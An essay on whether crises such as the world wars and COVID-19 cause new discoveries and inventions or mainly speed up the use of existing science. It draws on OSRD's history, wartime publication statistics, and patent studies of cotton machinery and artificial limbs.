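# Whether crises invent technologies or only deploy ones already within reach

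## Discovery, invention and scale-up: what the question asks

Radar, the atomic bomb and the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 are the standard examples of technologies that governments rushed into use in an emergency. Writers who want a similar push for another technology often cite them, especially the bomb, but it is less clear what these examples prove.

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons and found that it seemed to turn into much lighter elements. The physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the uranium nucleus was splitting, a process they called fission. Both the result and the explanation were in print by February 1939, according to *nuclear fission*, a chronology by the American Institute of Physics (AIP). American scientists set off the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, about six and a half years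 after the Berlin experiment.

According to one account of those years, physicists already had the essential knowledge before the war, and a government at war then paid to turn it into a weapon. This is the existing-science view, that in a crisis people mainly apply science they already have, and build things from it faster. The crisis-invention view is that emergencies also lead people to invent things, and sometimes discover things, that would otherwise have come much later or not at all. The directed-research view falls between these two, and is that a crisis can produce new knowledge where researchers can state what is missing as a clear question. Much of the disagreement is about what words mean, so this section defines them first.

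### The terms

A crisis is an urgent, high-stakes and often unforeseen threat, such as a war or a pandemic, that changes which research people fund and how fast researchers work. The first half of that definition follows the economists Gross and Sampat (2021) in *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*, who concede that deciding what counts as a crisis is partly subjective. The fall of Paris on 14 June 1940 was a crisis for the United States, although nobody had yet attacked the country. Within two weeks, President Franklin Roosevelt had created a committee of scientists to work on weapons.

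Urgency can justify research spending that would look inefficient in ordinary times. In *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* (2021), Gross and Sampat point out that spending too much on research in a crisis usually does far less harm than spending too little. A government may therefore sensibly pay several teams to attack the same problem by different routes, or build a factory before anyone knows whether the product works. A large, urgent effort run this way is called a crash programme.

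The American crash programmes of the Second World War mostly began in one agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). Roosevelt's *Executive Order 8807* (1941) created it to provide for "research on scientific and medical problems relating to the national defense". Vannevar Bush, an engineer who headed the Carnegie Institution of Washington, ran it. OSRD contracted most of its work out to universities and firms, and it favoured those likely to deliver soonest over spreading the money fairly. By Gross and Sampat's count, it spent about $536 million, or roughly $7.5 billion in 2020 dollars, on more than 2,500 contracts. That total excludes most of the cost of the atomic bomb, because the Army took over the fission work in 1943. Much of what historians know about the agency comes from the people who ran it. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (2022), Gross and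 Sampat advise caution with these accounts because those people had policies to promote. Bush, for example, argued in 1945 for public funding of basic research, partly on the ground that OSRD had depended on the basic knowledge it inherited.

A discovery is the finding of a previously unknown fact or principle about nature, such as fission. An invention is a new device or method that works, whether or not it needed a new discovery. One example is OSRD's proximity fuze, which used radar to set off an artillery shell at a fixed distance from its target. *RIP*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, makes a similar distinction and gives James Watt's steam engine as a famous case of invention preceding discovery. Watt built it before anyone had stated the laws of thermodynamics, and it later contributed a good deal to that science.

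Engineering and scale-up covers the remaining work of turning a working principle into a reliable product and making it in quantity. Penicillin is the clearest wartime example. The drug had already been discovered, but doctors needed far more of it. OSRD supported both chemical synthesis, which Bush and others expected to be the better route, and improved production of the natural drug. Synthesis failed during the war, and the armies got their penicillin from natural production.

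These categories overlap. A team at Bell Labs had to build the first transistor to show that a semiconductor could amplify a current, so the discovery honoured by the Nobel committee was also an invention. The historian of nuclear weapons Wellerstein (2014), answering a reader of *A bomb without Einstein?*, calls the distinction slippery. Discoveries, he says, tend to grow out of many small steps by many people, just as the motor car did. That is a fair warning against treating a discovery as the work of a single day in a single laboratory. The distinction is still useful, because the dispute is over whether an emergency can produce new knowledge of nature as readily as it produces factories.

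Official statistics cannot settle that dispute, because they classify research by its aim. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), a handbook for collecting research statistics, separates basic research, done with no particular application in mind, from applied research, which has a practical objective, and from experimental development, which aims at new or better products and processes. A weapons laboratory that happened to discover a new law of physics would still be counted as doing applied research. A wartime shift in spending from basic to applied research would therefore not show that discovery had stopped.

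### Three questions in one

When someone offers the bomb as proof of what a crisis can do, three claims are usually travelling together:

- The technology appeared during the crisis.
- It came sooner because of the crisis.
- It needed new science.

Dates alone are a poor guide to cause, because a technology prompted by a crisis may appear only after the crisis ends. OSRD's malaria programme helped to coordinate the testing of thousands of compounds in the search for a better treatment than the drug then in use. Its main result, chloroquine, came out of this wartime search but arrived too late for the war, so the programme failed if judged only by what appeared during the crisis. Similarly, synthetic penicillins reached the market in the 1950s, and some historians think the unsuccessful wartime effort to synthesise penicillin contributed to their development.

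The opposite mistake is to credit a crisis with a discovery that only happened to occur during it. Fission was discovered nine months before Germany invaded Poland. Had Hahn and Strassmann done the same experiment a year later, for the same reasons, fission would look like a wartime discovery even though the war had nothing to do with it.

A government can bring a technology forward by years without any new science, simply by paying for more factories and more people. It can also pay for new science and get nothing usable before the emergency ends. Evidence that the war hastened mass-produced penicillin therefore doesn't by itself show that wars produce discoveries. The fact that physicists knew about fission in 1939 also doesn't show that the bomb would have come by 1945 without the war.

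### How much sooner

A technology's counterfactual speed-up is the number of years between its actual arrival and the date when it would have arrived without the crisis. If the first atomic bomb, built in 1945, would otherwise have come in 1950, the speed-up was five years; if in 1965, it was twenty. Only the actual date is known, and Wellerstein doubts that anyone can know what would have happened if a single variable in the past had been different. Estimates are still possible, but they rest on indirect evidence, and each kind of evidence is incomplete in a different way.

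One kind is a rival who had nearly made the same discovery. The physicist Ernest Lawrence wrote soon after the war that if the Germans had kept fission secret, American scientists would have found it "within a few weeks", because a researcher named Abelson was about to do so. If Lawrence was right, fission would have been discovered at almost the same time without the Berlin laboratory. Clancy argues in *How common is independent discovery?* that lists of famous coincidences show that several people can hit on the same idea, but not how often this happens, because nobody drew the lists from a full survey of ideas. Such cases therefore don't establish that any idea close to existing knowledge will soon occur to somebody.

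Another kind compares countries. All five major powers of the Second World War tried to build an atomic bomb, and *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes this as something of a natural experiment. We can learn a good deal from the comparison about money, organisation and political commitment, but much less about what would have happened in peacetime, because all five countries were at war. Ord adds that chance played enough of a part that a second run might have ended differently.

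In early 1941, just before the push, the American committee on uranium thought a bomb was possible in theory but unlikely soon. British scientists, who had concluded that a bomb would be much easier to build, changed minds in Washington later that year. Wellerstein judges that without this change, the United States would probably not have had a bomb ready by the summer of 1945. That estimate leaves open how many years longer it would have taken.

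### A simple model

A small formula helps to keep the claims apart. Let D be the years of discovery a technology still needs, E the years of engineering at the ordinary pace, and k the factor by which a crisis speeds up the engineering. The total time to arrival is then

T = D + E/k.

In peacetime k is 1. Suppose a technology needs no further discovery and ten years of engineering, and a crash programme makes the engineering five times as fast. With D = 0, E = 10 and k = 5, ten years become two. Now suppose the same technology also lacks twenty years' worth of discovery. With D = 20, thirty years become twenty-two. (The numbers are invented.)

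The crisis saves eight years in both cases, because the speed-up in this model is E(1 − 1/k), which does not depend on D. But D determines whether the technology arrives soon enough to help people in the emergency. A technology that arrives in two years can affect a six-year war, but with these values of E and k, any technology that needs more than four years of discovery will arrive too late. Even if more money doubled k from 5 to 10, the long case would only fall from twenty-two years to twenty-one, and no value of k can bring it below twenty.

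When D is zero, the technology rests on mature science, meaning that people know what they must build and why it should work before the crisis effort begins. On the existing-science view, the famous successes had a D close to zero, and a crisis changes k and little else. Opponents of this view think a crisis can shrink D as well. If an emergency also halved the years of discovery, the thirty-year technology would take twelve years instead of twenty-two. The same question arises for advanced AI if it still needs an idea that nobody has had.

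The formula's main weakness is that it adds the stages together, as if engineering started only when discovery finished, whereas people in a hurry overlap the two. In the fission project, fear of a German bomb led to what the historian James Baxter, quoted by Gross and Sampat, called a "telescoping of stages". Pilot plants ran while laboratory research was still going on, and builders put up the huge production plants before they had learned from the pilot plants what would go wrong. This overlap makes T smaller than the sum. If four years of discovery and two of compressed engineering end together, the project takes four years instead of six. But overlapping the stages also risks spending money on the wrong plant.

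Discovery and engineering also affect each other, which is harder to account for with algebra. The OECD manual warns that the order of its three categories implies no sequence, and that development can inform basic research. Issues in Science and Technology gives an example from the semiconductor industry. Engineers developed a new kind of transistor in which current flows through a very thin layer. The physicist Klaus von Klitzing used that layer to study conduction and found that under certain conditions the voltage rises in uniform steps, a discovery that won him the 1985 Nobel Prize. Faster engineering can therefore shorten the wait for a discovery by giving scientists something new to measure. It can also lengthen the wait, or at least reveal that it was always longer than anyone thought, when builders run into a problem that no known science covers. So nobody can know D at the start,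 and people who plan a programme believing that D is zero may find out otherwise only partway through building the factory.

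## The case that crises only apply science already known

The people who ran American war research judged soon afterwards that they had mostly applied what scientists already knew. Their testimony is the main historical support for the view that crises only apply existing science, and economists and policy writers still repeat it. Statistical studies of scientists' output around the two world wars also seem to support this view, although they mostly measure something slightly different.

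### What the people in charge said

According to TIME, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the Los Alamos laboratory while it built the atomic bomb, told Congress in 1945 that what happened during the war "was not science". He said its whole spirit had been one of "frantic and rather ruthless exploitation of the known", which he contrasted with the "sober, modest attempt to penetrate the unknown".

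James Conant, the president of Harvard, chaired the branch of OSRD that developed weapons. Gross and Sampat quote his 1947 statement that "further advances in pure science for the most part were suspended" during the war. He explained that time was short, so "the basic knowledge at hand had to be turned to good account".

Bush (1945), the head of OSRD, told the president in *Science—the Endless Frontier* that most war research had involved "the application of existing scientific knowledge" rather than basic research. He attributed radar to "painstaking scientific research over many years".

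In his chapter on disease, Bush also wrote that the war's striking medical advances were possible only because researchers had a large "backlog" of data from basic research done before the war. Later writers have often borrowed the word. Bush used it only for medicine, but *The Auspicious History — and Future — of Basic Science Research* (2020), from the American think tank R Street Institute, applies it to war research in general, with radar, the atomic bomb and the computer as examples.

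Extending Bush's claim about medicine to all war research does limited harm, since he made a similar point about war research elsewhere in the report. But he made the broader point less strongly. He claimed that the medical advances could not have happened without earlier work, but only that most war research applied existing knowledge. Some of it may not have, and his statement doesn't show what OSRD might have found if it had tried to do more basic research.

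Both statements relied on an idea that Bush called "scientific capital". He argued that basic research builds up a fund of knowledge that every practical application draws on. A country at war draws on it heavily and adds little. "We have been living on our fat," he wrote. The comparison with money is imperfect, because knowledge does not run out when people use it. Many radio engineers can rely on the same theory of electromagnetic waves. But a country can run short of easy applications that nobody has yet tried, and of people with the training to find new ones.

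Gross and Sampat reach much the same conclusion. In their account, military need set OSRD's priorities, and because the work was urgent, the agency "mostly had to take basic science as given". The contracts fit this description. Radar and rockets account for about $190 million of the $401 million that OSRD's weapons branch authorised in Gross and Sampat's figures, most of which start in 1943.

The R Street Institute applied the argument to COVID-19 before there were vaccines. It warned that policymakers too often conclude from the Second World War that a government can "simply order up scientific knowledge". It expected virus tests and a vaccine to come from existing fields such as molecular biology and genomics, but thought a new paradigm in virology, comparable to the discovery of the gene, would require basic research that nobody had yet done.

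R Street's example of the computer is less convincing. The first electronic computers, the British Colossus and the American ENIAC, came out of wartime government projects. R Street traces their science to George Boole, a mathematician who devised a two-valued algebra in the 1840s, and to Claude Shannon, an engineer who realised nearly a century later that it applied to electrical switches. This is true, but every invention rests on old science if you go back that far, and nobody could have worked out from Boole's algebra how to build ENIAC. If "already known" means only that some relevant principle was in print, the existing-science view is true of every invention, and we learn nothing about crises from it. The stricter claim that the science was already mature is more interesting.

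### How far to trust them

Bush was asking for about $10 million for basic research at the outset, rising to perhaps $50 million a year. His rival, Senator Harley Kilgore, wanted a science foundation that would both fund research and direct it towards chosen social ends. If Congress had believed that directed war research produced its own discoveries, Kilgore's plan would have looked much stronger. Bush therefore had a strong reason to stress how much OSRD had depended on research that scientists had done out of curiosity before the war.

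Oppenheimer also had a reason to say that wartime laboratories were a poor model of how science works. He was testifying on a bill to put atomic research under government control. He supported the bill only half-heartedly and insisted that total control should not be the pattern for the future.

These motives are a reason for caution, but they don't make the testimony false. In some respects it ran against both men's interests, because they were playing down the originality of work that had made them famous. Roosevelt had already described OSRD as "applying existing scientific knowledge" to the technical problems of war in his November 1944 letter asking Bush to write the report. That confirmation is weaker than it looks, however, because Roosevelt presumably knew about OSRD's work largely through Bush.

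It is also unclear what these men counted as science. Oppenheimer was a theoretical physicist, and when he spoke of penetrating the unknown he may well have meant discovering the basic laws of matter. Measuring an unknown property of a metal because a bomb designer needs the number is also a discovery, if a humble one. Oppenheimer could have seen dozens of such findings at Los Alamos and still have said sincerely that the work there was not science. His testimony is therefore good evidence that the wartime physicists made few fundamental advances, but much weaker evidence that they had nothing left to find out.

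### Why urgency might crowd out discovery

The existing-science view also needs an explanation of why a crisis should favour application over discovery. The same writers provide most of that explanation, based on deadlines, secrecy and the movement of researchers between problems.

Bush thought that some fraction of basic research projects would certainly lead to useful discoveries, but that nobody could say in advance which ones, and that many important discoveries had come from experiments done for quite different purposes. Funding such research is reasonable for a country that can wait, but not for an agency that needs a particular answer by a particular date. OSRD preferred quick results and wrote contracts for periods as short as six months, with an informal understanding that it would renew them if the work went well. For peacetime, Bush wanted an agency that could commit money for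 five years or more, because research "ceases to be basic if immediate results are expected".

A deadline can change which project is worth funding. Suppose an agency can fund either a sure improvement to an existing weapon, worth 1, or a long shot with a 10% chance of yielding something worth 30. With unlimited time, the long shot is better because its expected value is 3. But if only a quarter of the successes would come before the war ends, and later ones are worth nothing to the people fighting it, the long shot's expected value falls to 0.1 × 0.25 × 30 = 0.75, less than that of the sure improvement.

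A deadline needn't discourage speculative research when a government thinks that one new device could decide the war. If the long shot might do that and is worth 300, its expected value is 7.5 even with the deadline, and an agency with enough money can pay for both projects, which is the reasoning behind a crash programme. Deadlines discourage speculative research mainly where modest improvements would do, or where a breakthrough would come too late to matter.

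Secrecy slows discovery by keeping researchers from learning what others have found. Bush admitted that OSRD had made groups of scientists work on specialised problems while knowing rather little about what other groups were doing. He wrote that everyone concerned understood this prevented the "cross-fertilization" on which fruitful science depends. Oppenheimer told Congress that scientists' gossip was "the lifeblood of physics".

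One of Bush's remarks about secrecy also counts a little against his own view. He reported numerous cases in which separate wartime groups had independently discovered "the same truth". Secrecy led these groups to duplicate work, but they were still making discoveries. Bush doesn't say whether these were facts about nature or only useful techniques. Secrecy was not uniform, since the army and navy allowed the publication of most medical results, and several hundred articles had appeared in the journals by the middle of 1945.

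Moving researchers to war work probably did the most lasting damage. Bush noted that radar took many of its leaders away from studying the atomic nucleus. The United States also went further than its allies in taking students out of science. All physically fit graduate science students went into the armed forces, except those already in war research. Bush estimated the resulting shortfall at about 150,000 bachelor's degrees in science and technology, and expected the country to lack about 17,000 people with advanced degrees by 1955. A doctorate took at least six years from college entry, so most of this loss would appear only after the war.

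These mechanisms imply that a crisis slows science as a whole, which can be true even if projects such as radar or the bomb depended on new discoveries. Suppose a war halves the number of discoveries a country's scientists make, but those still at work concentrate on the questions its weapons projects need answered. Science would be worse off overall, yet the crisis would still have produced discoveries, and perhaps brought some of them forward by years. Most of the available statistics are about science as a whole.

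### What happened to scientists after 1914

The most careful of these studies, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger's *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), examines what happened when the First World War split the world's scientists into two camps, the Allies and the Central Powers. It combines censuses of university scientists with papers from 160 leading journals, Nobel Prize nominations and the text of about 2.5 million American patents.

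The First World War severely disrupted scientific exchange between the two sides. Before the war, a German journal of analytical chemistry reached the Harvard library about 26 days after publication; in 1917 it took around 500 days. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies and did not formally end the boycott until 1926.

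The share of references that went to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85%, relative to references to domestic work. Iaria and colleagues conclude that most scientists didn't know about the newer work, because references to the enemy's pre-war papers did not fall in the same way. If scientists had read the enemy's recent papers and refused to cite them out of resentment, they would probably have stopped citing the older ones too.

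To see whether this ignorance did any harm, they compared scientists in fields that had depended on foreign research with those in fields that had not. Their main example is American biochemists. Before the war, 32% of the biochemists' references to frontier research (the most heavily cited work) were to papers from what became the enemy camp, mainly Germany. American biologists relied more on research from home. After 1914, the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'.

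Scientists' output fell most when the knowledge they were missing was of the highest quality. Those who had relied on the top 1% of research lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%. In absolute terms, the more productive half of scientists lost 5 to 15 times as much output as the other half.

The quality of papers could have risen even as their number fell, so Iaria and colleagues also looked for signs of new ideas and of their later use in technology. Scientists who had depended on the other camp produced less Nobel-nominated work and introduced fewer words that no earlier paper title had contained. They also introduced fewer new words that later appeared in patents. One new word from the period, "magnetron", the name of a valve used to generate radio waves, appears 9,638 times in patents.

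The harm that Iaria and colleagues measured came from losing access to foreign ideas, so it doesn't prove that wars are bad for discovery overall. To isolate the effect of that loss, they used statistical controls to remove anything that affected all scientists in a given year and, in further tests, anything that affected a whole field within one camp. Those controls would have removed any effect the war had on all Allied chemists, whether deadlines made them less inventive or urgency made them more so.

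The timing supports this reading, because isolation still had an effect in peacetime. Iaria and colleagues measured how similar the titles of papers from the two camps were, to gauge whether scientists were working on the same things. Relative to the similarity of papers from home, the similarity between camps fell by 0.46 standard deviations during the war and by 0.53 during the boycott, when the fighting and the emergency were over.

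The study strongly supports the part of the mechanism that involves secrecy and lost exchange, but provides almost no evidence about deadlines. Crises also differ in how much they isolate people. In the autumn of 1940, British and American researchers began to share plans and prototypes of military technology, which gave each side access to work that would otherwise have been kept secret from it. Measuring the effect of urgency alone would require comparing scientists with equal access to other people's work, only some of whom were under pressure to deliver, and neither world war provides a clean comparison of that kind.

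### What happens when scientists change subject

Another way to test the mechanism is to follow researchers who leave their usual subject, as the nuclear physicists did when they took up radar. Hill and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, measured how far each new piece of work departed from its author's earlier work. For papers, they compared the journals cited in the new paper with those the researcher had cited before. Across millions of papers and patents, they found that the impact of new work falls as researchers move further from their earlier work, a loss they call the pivot penalty. The penalty also affected the many scientists who turned to COVID-19 in 2020.

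The finding suggests that a government cannot make up for a shortage of specialists just by redirecting clever researchers from other fields. If a crisis technology still needs a discovery in a field where few people work, the newcomers will on average produce less influential research than they did in their original fields. That fits the existing-science view well, since an emergency effort should then do best where many experts already work.

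There are reasons to be cautious about the pivot penalty. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer of an earlier version of the study thought that Hill and colleagues had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough. The reviewer also raised alternative explanations, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer, and questioned the use of journals instead of fields as the unit of analysis. If other scientists take longer to recognise a newcomer's work, for example, some of the penalty is only a delay.

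Impact on other researchers is also a doubtful measure of success in an emergency. A chemist who spends 1943 making an explosive more stable may help win the war without writing anything that others cite. Even if researchers who change subject do worse on average, a few can still succeed spectacularly, which may be all that a crisis programme needs. Bush's nuclear physicists moved a long way from their own subject and became leaders in radar.

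Hill and colleagues compare the work that people do after moving to a new field with work closer to what they did before. Such data also cannot show the loss that worried Bush most, the discoveries that the physicists would have made about the nucleus if they had stayed with it.

### Publications in wartime

The number of scientific papers falls in wartime, as expected if wars suspend pure science. According to *A Century of Science* (2017), the yearly number of publications has doubled about every twelve years since 1900, departing from this trend only around 1915 and 1940. Cardona's *The disaster of the Nazi-power in science* found the same two breaks in a database that included patents.

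Publication fell particularly steeply in physics. Perc (2013), in *Self-organization of progress across the century of physics*, found that the Physical Review, the leading American physics journal, published nearly 100 papers a month before and after the Second World War, but fewer than 10 a month during it. Perc took this to confirm that war slows scientific progress, "or at least" that it hinders the spread of new knowledge.

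Perc's sentence allows two very different possibilities, that physicists stopped making discoveries or that they made as many as ever and the army kept the results secret. The Physical Review would have shrunk just as much either way. American physicists in those years were working on radar and the bomb, which were among the most secret projects in the country, so the journal's size is very poor evidence of how much they discovered.

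Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, fitted growth curves to publication counts from four large databases and used statistical methods to identify where one period ended and the next began. They found a separate slump from 1936 to 1943 in the physical and technical sciences, but none in the life sciences. This is roughly what one would expect if the military had classified the physicists' results and let most of the doctors publish. One would also expect it if the physicists had moved to weapons work while biologists stayed where they were, so the comparison cannot distinguish secrecy from diversion. Both explanations also make the 1936 start hard to explain, because the war in Europe did not begin until 1939.

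Bornmann and colleagues also found that the total stock of British publications grew by 2.62% a year between 1940 and 1948, a rate that would double it in about 27 years. From then until 1959 it grew by 6.80% a year, enough to double it in under 11 years. They caution that the slower wartime growth does not mean research declined. They believe it continued in secret, "possibly with even more vigor", and say its results arguably led to discoveries after the war.

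The postwar record offers a rough check on that suggestion. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Bornmann and Mutz (2014) studied the dates of the works that scientists cite and found a clear dip for the years of the Second World War. They quote van Raan on the "astonishing 'recovery'" that followed each world war and returned science to about the level one would have projected from the years before it. If physicists had merely been storing up publishable discoveries, one might expect a surge above the old trend as the secrets came out. A return to the trend suggests that much of the missing work never reached the journals, either because nobody did it or because nobody wrote it up.

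The recovery also counts against Bush's prediction that trained scientists would be scarce well into the 1950s. If the war had badly depleted what he called scientific capital, science should have taken longer to return to its old path. Bush could have replied that governments prevented the damage by spending heavily on research after 1945, as he had urged, but the publication counts can't show whether that happened.

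The COVID-19 pandemic was urgent and global but, unlike in wartime, researchers published most of their work on it openly. According to *Publications during COVID-19 times* (2023), scientists published more articles and reviews in 2021 than past trends would have predicted. The excess was largest in the life sciences and biomedicine, the fields closest to the emergency. Urgency alone therefore does not make the scientific literature shrink, and the wartime falls were probably due more to secrecy, conscription and the transfer of scientists to weapons work. The additional papers of 2021 did not necessarily contain additional discoveries. Some must have reported work from before the pandemic, and Hill and colleagues' results suggest that papers by newcomers to the subject had less influence than those researchers' usual work.

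## The case that crises cause invention

Many inventors never write a scientific paper, so journals can shrink in wartime while workshops produce more new devices than before. People who think crises cause invention therefore look mainly at patents, products and whole industries. They can accept that war takes scientists away from their own research and still hold that it leads to inventions.

### Why an emergency might produce inventions

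An emergency creates demand for inventions. When an army suddenly needs thousands of artificial legs, a better leg is worth far more to its inventor than it was a year earlier, and mechanics who would have worked on something else turn to legs instead. A government can also order a device that does not yet exist. The historian William McNeill called this "command technology" in *The Pursuit of Power* (1982). In the late nineteenth century, naval officials began to specify the performance they wanted from a new gun or ship, and private firms had to work out how to achieve it.

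Emergencies also bring together people who would not normally meet. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *Crisis Innovation*, quote Conant's view that the basic problem of wartime science was to connect laboratories, pilot plants and factories with one another and with the battlefront. Pfizer, for example, was a chemical manufacturer in the 1930s whose main product was citric acid, which it made by fermentation. It had little experience of developing drugs, but the penicillin project needed people who could grow mould in bulk. Pfizer became the US Army's largest supplier of penicillin and went on to develop other antibiotics after the war.

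A crash programme can also back several routes at once. If three independent routes each have a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The gain is much smaller if the routes are not independent, because three designs that depend on the same missing discovery will probably fail together.

Ruttan (2006), in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*, applied the argument to whole industries. He reviewed the American aircraft, nuclear power, computer, semiconductor and internet industries, as well as communications and Earth-observation satellites. He judged that each would have been "substantially delayed" without military support for research, development and procurement.

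If Ruttan was right, each of these technologies arrived much sooner than it would have otherwise. But his claim is about military spending, much of which came in Cold War years when the United States was not fighting a major war. An air force that buys electronics steadily for twenty years is not responding to an emergency. Ruttan also chose industries that succeeded, and armed forces have presumably paid for many projects that led nowhere. In the book of the same title, he thought military procurement was unlikely to become an important source of revolutionary technologies again without a major war.

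The economic historian John Nef had argued nearly the opposite in *War and Human Progress* (1950). He thought that war had, on balance, held industry back, and that the science and skill behind modern weapons had mostly developed in peaceful conditions and for peaceful reasons. Historians can find plenty of examples for either side, but examples don't show what inventors would have done without the war. Economists have tried to find out by comparing fields that a war affected with similar fields that it did not.

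### Cotton machinery in the 1860s

The American Civil War is an unusually clean test because it disrupted an industry in a country that was not fighting. In 1860, British cotton mills got 77% of their raw cotton from the United States. After the war began in April 1861 and the Union navy blockaded the southern ports, the industry's output fell by as much as half, and the mills had to turn to other suppliers, mainly India, which had provided 17% of their cotton before the war.

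Indian cotton was harder to prepare for spinning. Its seeds were unusually small and clung tightly to the plant. The saw gin, developed to remove the seeds from American cotton, tended to cut up the Indian fibres. Shippers also compressed the cotton for the long voyage, and middlemen added dirt or salt water to make it heavier. Mill owners could therefore describe quite precisely the machines they lacked, which would have to open and clean this cotton without damaging it.

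Hanlon (2014), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, used British patent applications from 1855 to 1876 to see whether inventors responded. He divided machinery for preparing and spinning cotton into 22 types, of which three dealt with the main problems of Indian cotton. These three were gins, machines for opening and beating packed cotton, and the parts of carding machines that removed dirt. He compared them with the other 19 types.

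Before the war, the three types made up about 4–6% of the patents. Their share rose above 15% during the war, peaked in 1863 and fell back to 6% by 1867. In Hanlon's main estimate, patenting in the three types roughly tripled during the war relative to the other 19. To check whether this could be chance, he repeated the calculation for all 1,540 possible sets of three types, and almost none showed a rise as large. A much more cautious test, designed for small numbers of groups, put the probability of chance alone producing such a result at about 4%.

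Patents are a poor measure if most of them are worthless, so Hanlon also did a separate count of those whose owners paid a fee after three years to keep them in force. Fewer than 18% of owners did so. These patents rose nearly fourfold relative to the comparison group, although this result did not pass the more cautious test. The order books of Dobson & Barlow, a large machine maker, show that new designs reached customers. The firm apparently made no gins before the war, then made four different designs in four years.

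The mills also wasted less Indian cotton. Hanlon estimated that the share of its weight lost in the mills fell from about 22% in 1862, when the figure for other cotton was 9.6%, to between 15.5% and 17.9% by 1866–68. The calculation is rough, and better handling of the crop in India may explain part of the improvement.

Prices provide further evidence that the inventions mattered. Indian cotton should have become cheaper relative to American cotton as its relative supply grew, and at first it did. But from late 1862 its relative price recovered, and it stayed at or above its pre-war level until 1874. Cotton from Brazil and Egypt also became more plentiful relative to American cotton, but inventors had little reason to design machines for such small suppliers, and its relative price stayed low.

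This is strong evidence that a crisis can cause invention even without a government programme, since the British government hardly intervened in the cotton market. Inventors of carding machinery responded first, mostly with modest changes to parts of existing machines. Gin patents peaked later, in 1863–64, and often described entirely new machines and sometimes new ways of ginning. None of this required discovering a new fact about nature, so in the model T = D + E/k, the years of discovery still needed, D, were close to zero from the start.

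It is harder to say what the British gave up in return. Suppose two fields each produce ten patents a year, and a shortage then draws half the inventors in one field into the other. The second field will then produce fifteen patents and the first five, a ratio of three to one, but the total will still be twenty. Total patents in cotton preparation and spinning rose substantially, so Hanlon's result was not merely a shift of inventors within that category. But inventors could have come from other trades, and patent counts don't measure what they would otherwise have made.

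British inventors also had some reason to expect a lasting market. Many people thought the American South could not produce as much cotton without slavery, so the shift to other suppliers might outlast the war. A private inventor would have much less reason to design a new machine for an emergency that everyone expected to end in six months.

### Artificial limbs after two wars

About 35,000 Union soldiers survived the Civil War with an amputated limb. The First World War left an estimated 300,000 such veterans worldwide, and American manufacturers helped supply European countries as well as their own. *Demand Shocks, Procurement Policies, and the Nature of Medical Innovation* (Clemens and Rogers, 2023) examines how inventors responded. It compares American patents for prosthetic devices with patents for other medical and mechanical inventions before and during each boom in demand.

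Averaged over the two wars, patenting of prosthetic devices rose to about 2.6 times the level expected from comparison fields. It rose to about 3.4 times that level in the American Civil War and twice that level in the First World War. British inventors patented many more artificial limbs during the First World War, when Britain was fighting, but not during the American Civil War. In Spain, which fought in neither war, patenting did not rise in either period. A general advance in the field is therefore unlikely to have caused the booms.

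James Hanger, who was injured in the first skirmishes of the Civil War, had invented and produced an artificial limb within six months. The number of manufacturers grew from five in 1859 to at least 17 by 1865. Firms with patents supplied nearly all the artificial legs that Union veterans received up to May 1866, though patents may not always have meant better limbs.

Clemens and Rogers also looked at what the inventors were trying to improve. They read about 1,200 patents closely, noted the qualities each one stressed, and trained a computer model to extend this coding to about 750,000 patents. For the British patents, they used keyword searches instead. The table shows how the share of prosthetic patents stressing each quality changed, in percentage points, from the years before each war.

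| Quality stressed in the patent | United States, Civil War | United States, First World War | Britain, First World War |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost | +15.2 | +7.9 | +2.8 |
| Simplicity | +23.8 | +4.3 | +22.6 |
| Comfort | +15.0 | −11.9 | −23.0 |
| Attachments for work | +4.9 | +6.5 | +11.2 |

The differences mostly fit what the buyers wanted. In the Civil War, the Union government paid a fixed $75 for a leg and $50 for an arm, and makers generally could not charge veterans more. One leading manufacturer said a leg cost $150 to make, so firms had to find a cheaper way to make limbs before they could profit. Veterans chose from an approved list, which gave inventors a reason to make limbs comfortable. By the First World War, military doctors had much more control over the choice, and they cared about getting men back to work. Inventors therefore focused less on comfort and more on attachments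 for hammering, welding and woodworking.

The American increase in work attachments was only marginally significant. The British figures complicate the price explanation, because British inventors' emphasis on simplicity rose almost as much in the First World War as American inventors' had in the Civil War. Even so, the contrast over comfort is large and appears in both countries' patents. It suggests that the people who pay during an emergency can influence what inventors make as well as how much they invent.

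Neither boom in patents lasted. When the government offered Union veterans a choice between a replacement limb and cash after the Civil War, most took the cash. Clemens and Rogers take this as a sign that the limbs were still not very good. A surge of invention can therefore leave the basic problem largely unsolved. These inventors were designing knee joints and cheaper ways of making them, and there is no sign that they discovered new principles of anatomy or mechanics. The comparison also doesn't show what the new manufacturers did before they entered the business.

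### What OSRD's money left behind

Private buyers and simple purchasing schemes drove much of the invention in those earlier cases. OSRD instead paid directly for research, and Gross and Sampat traced the effects of that funding over the following decades. *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes how they matched OSRD's contracts to American patents and compared patenting in the same technologies abroad. By 1970, patenting in the fields OSRD had supported was more than 50% higher in the United States than in Britain and France.

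The gap is hard to interpret on its own because Britain had its own large programme of war research, France was under German occupation, and both came out of the war poorer than the United States. The comparison of American counties is more informative because it holds the country constant. Where OSRD had concentrated its work, patenting in the relevant fields surged during the war, fell back to its pre-war level, and only later took off and kept growing.

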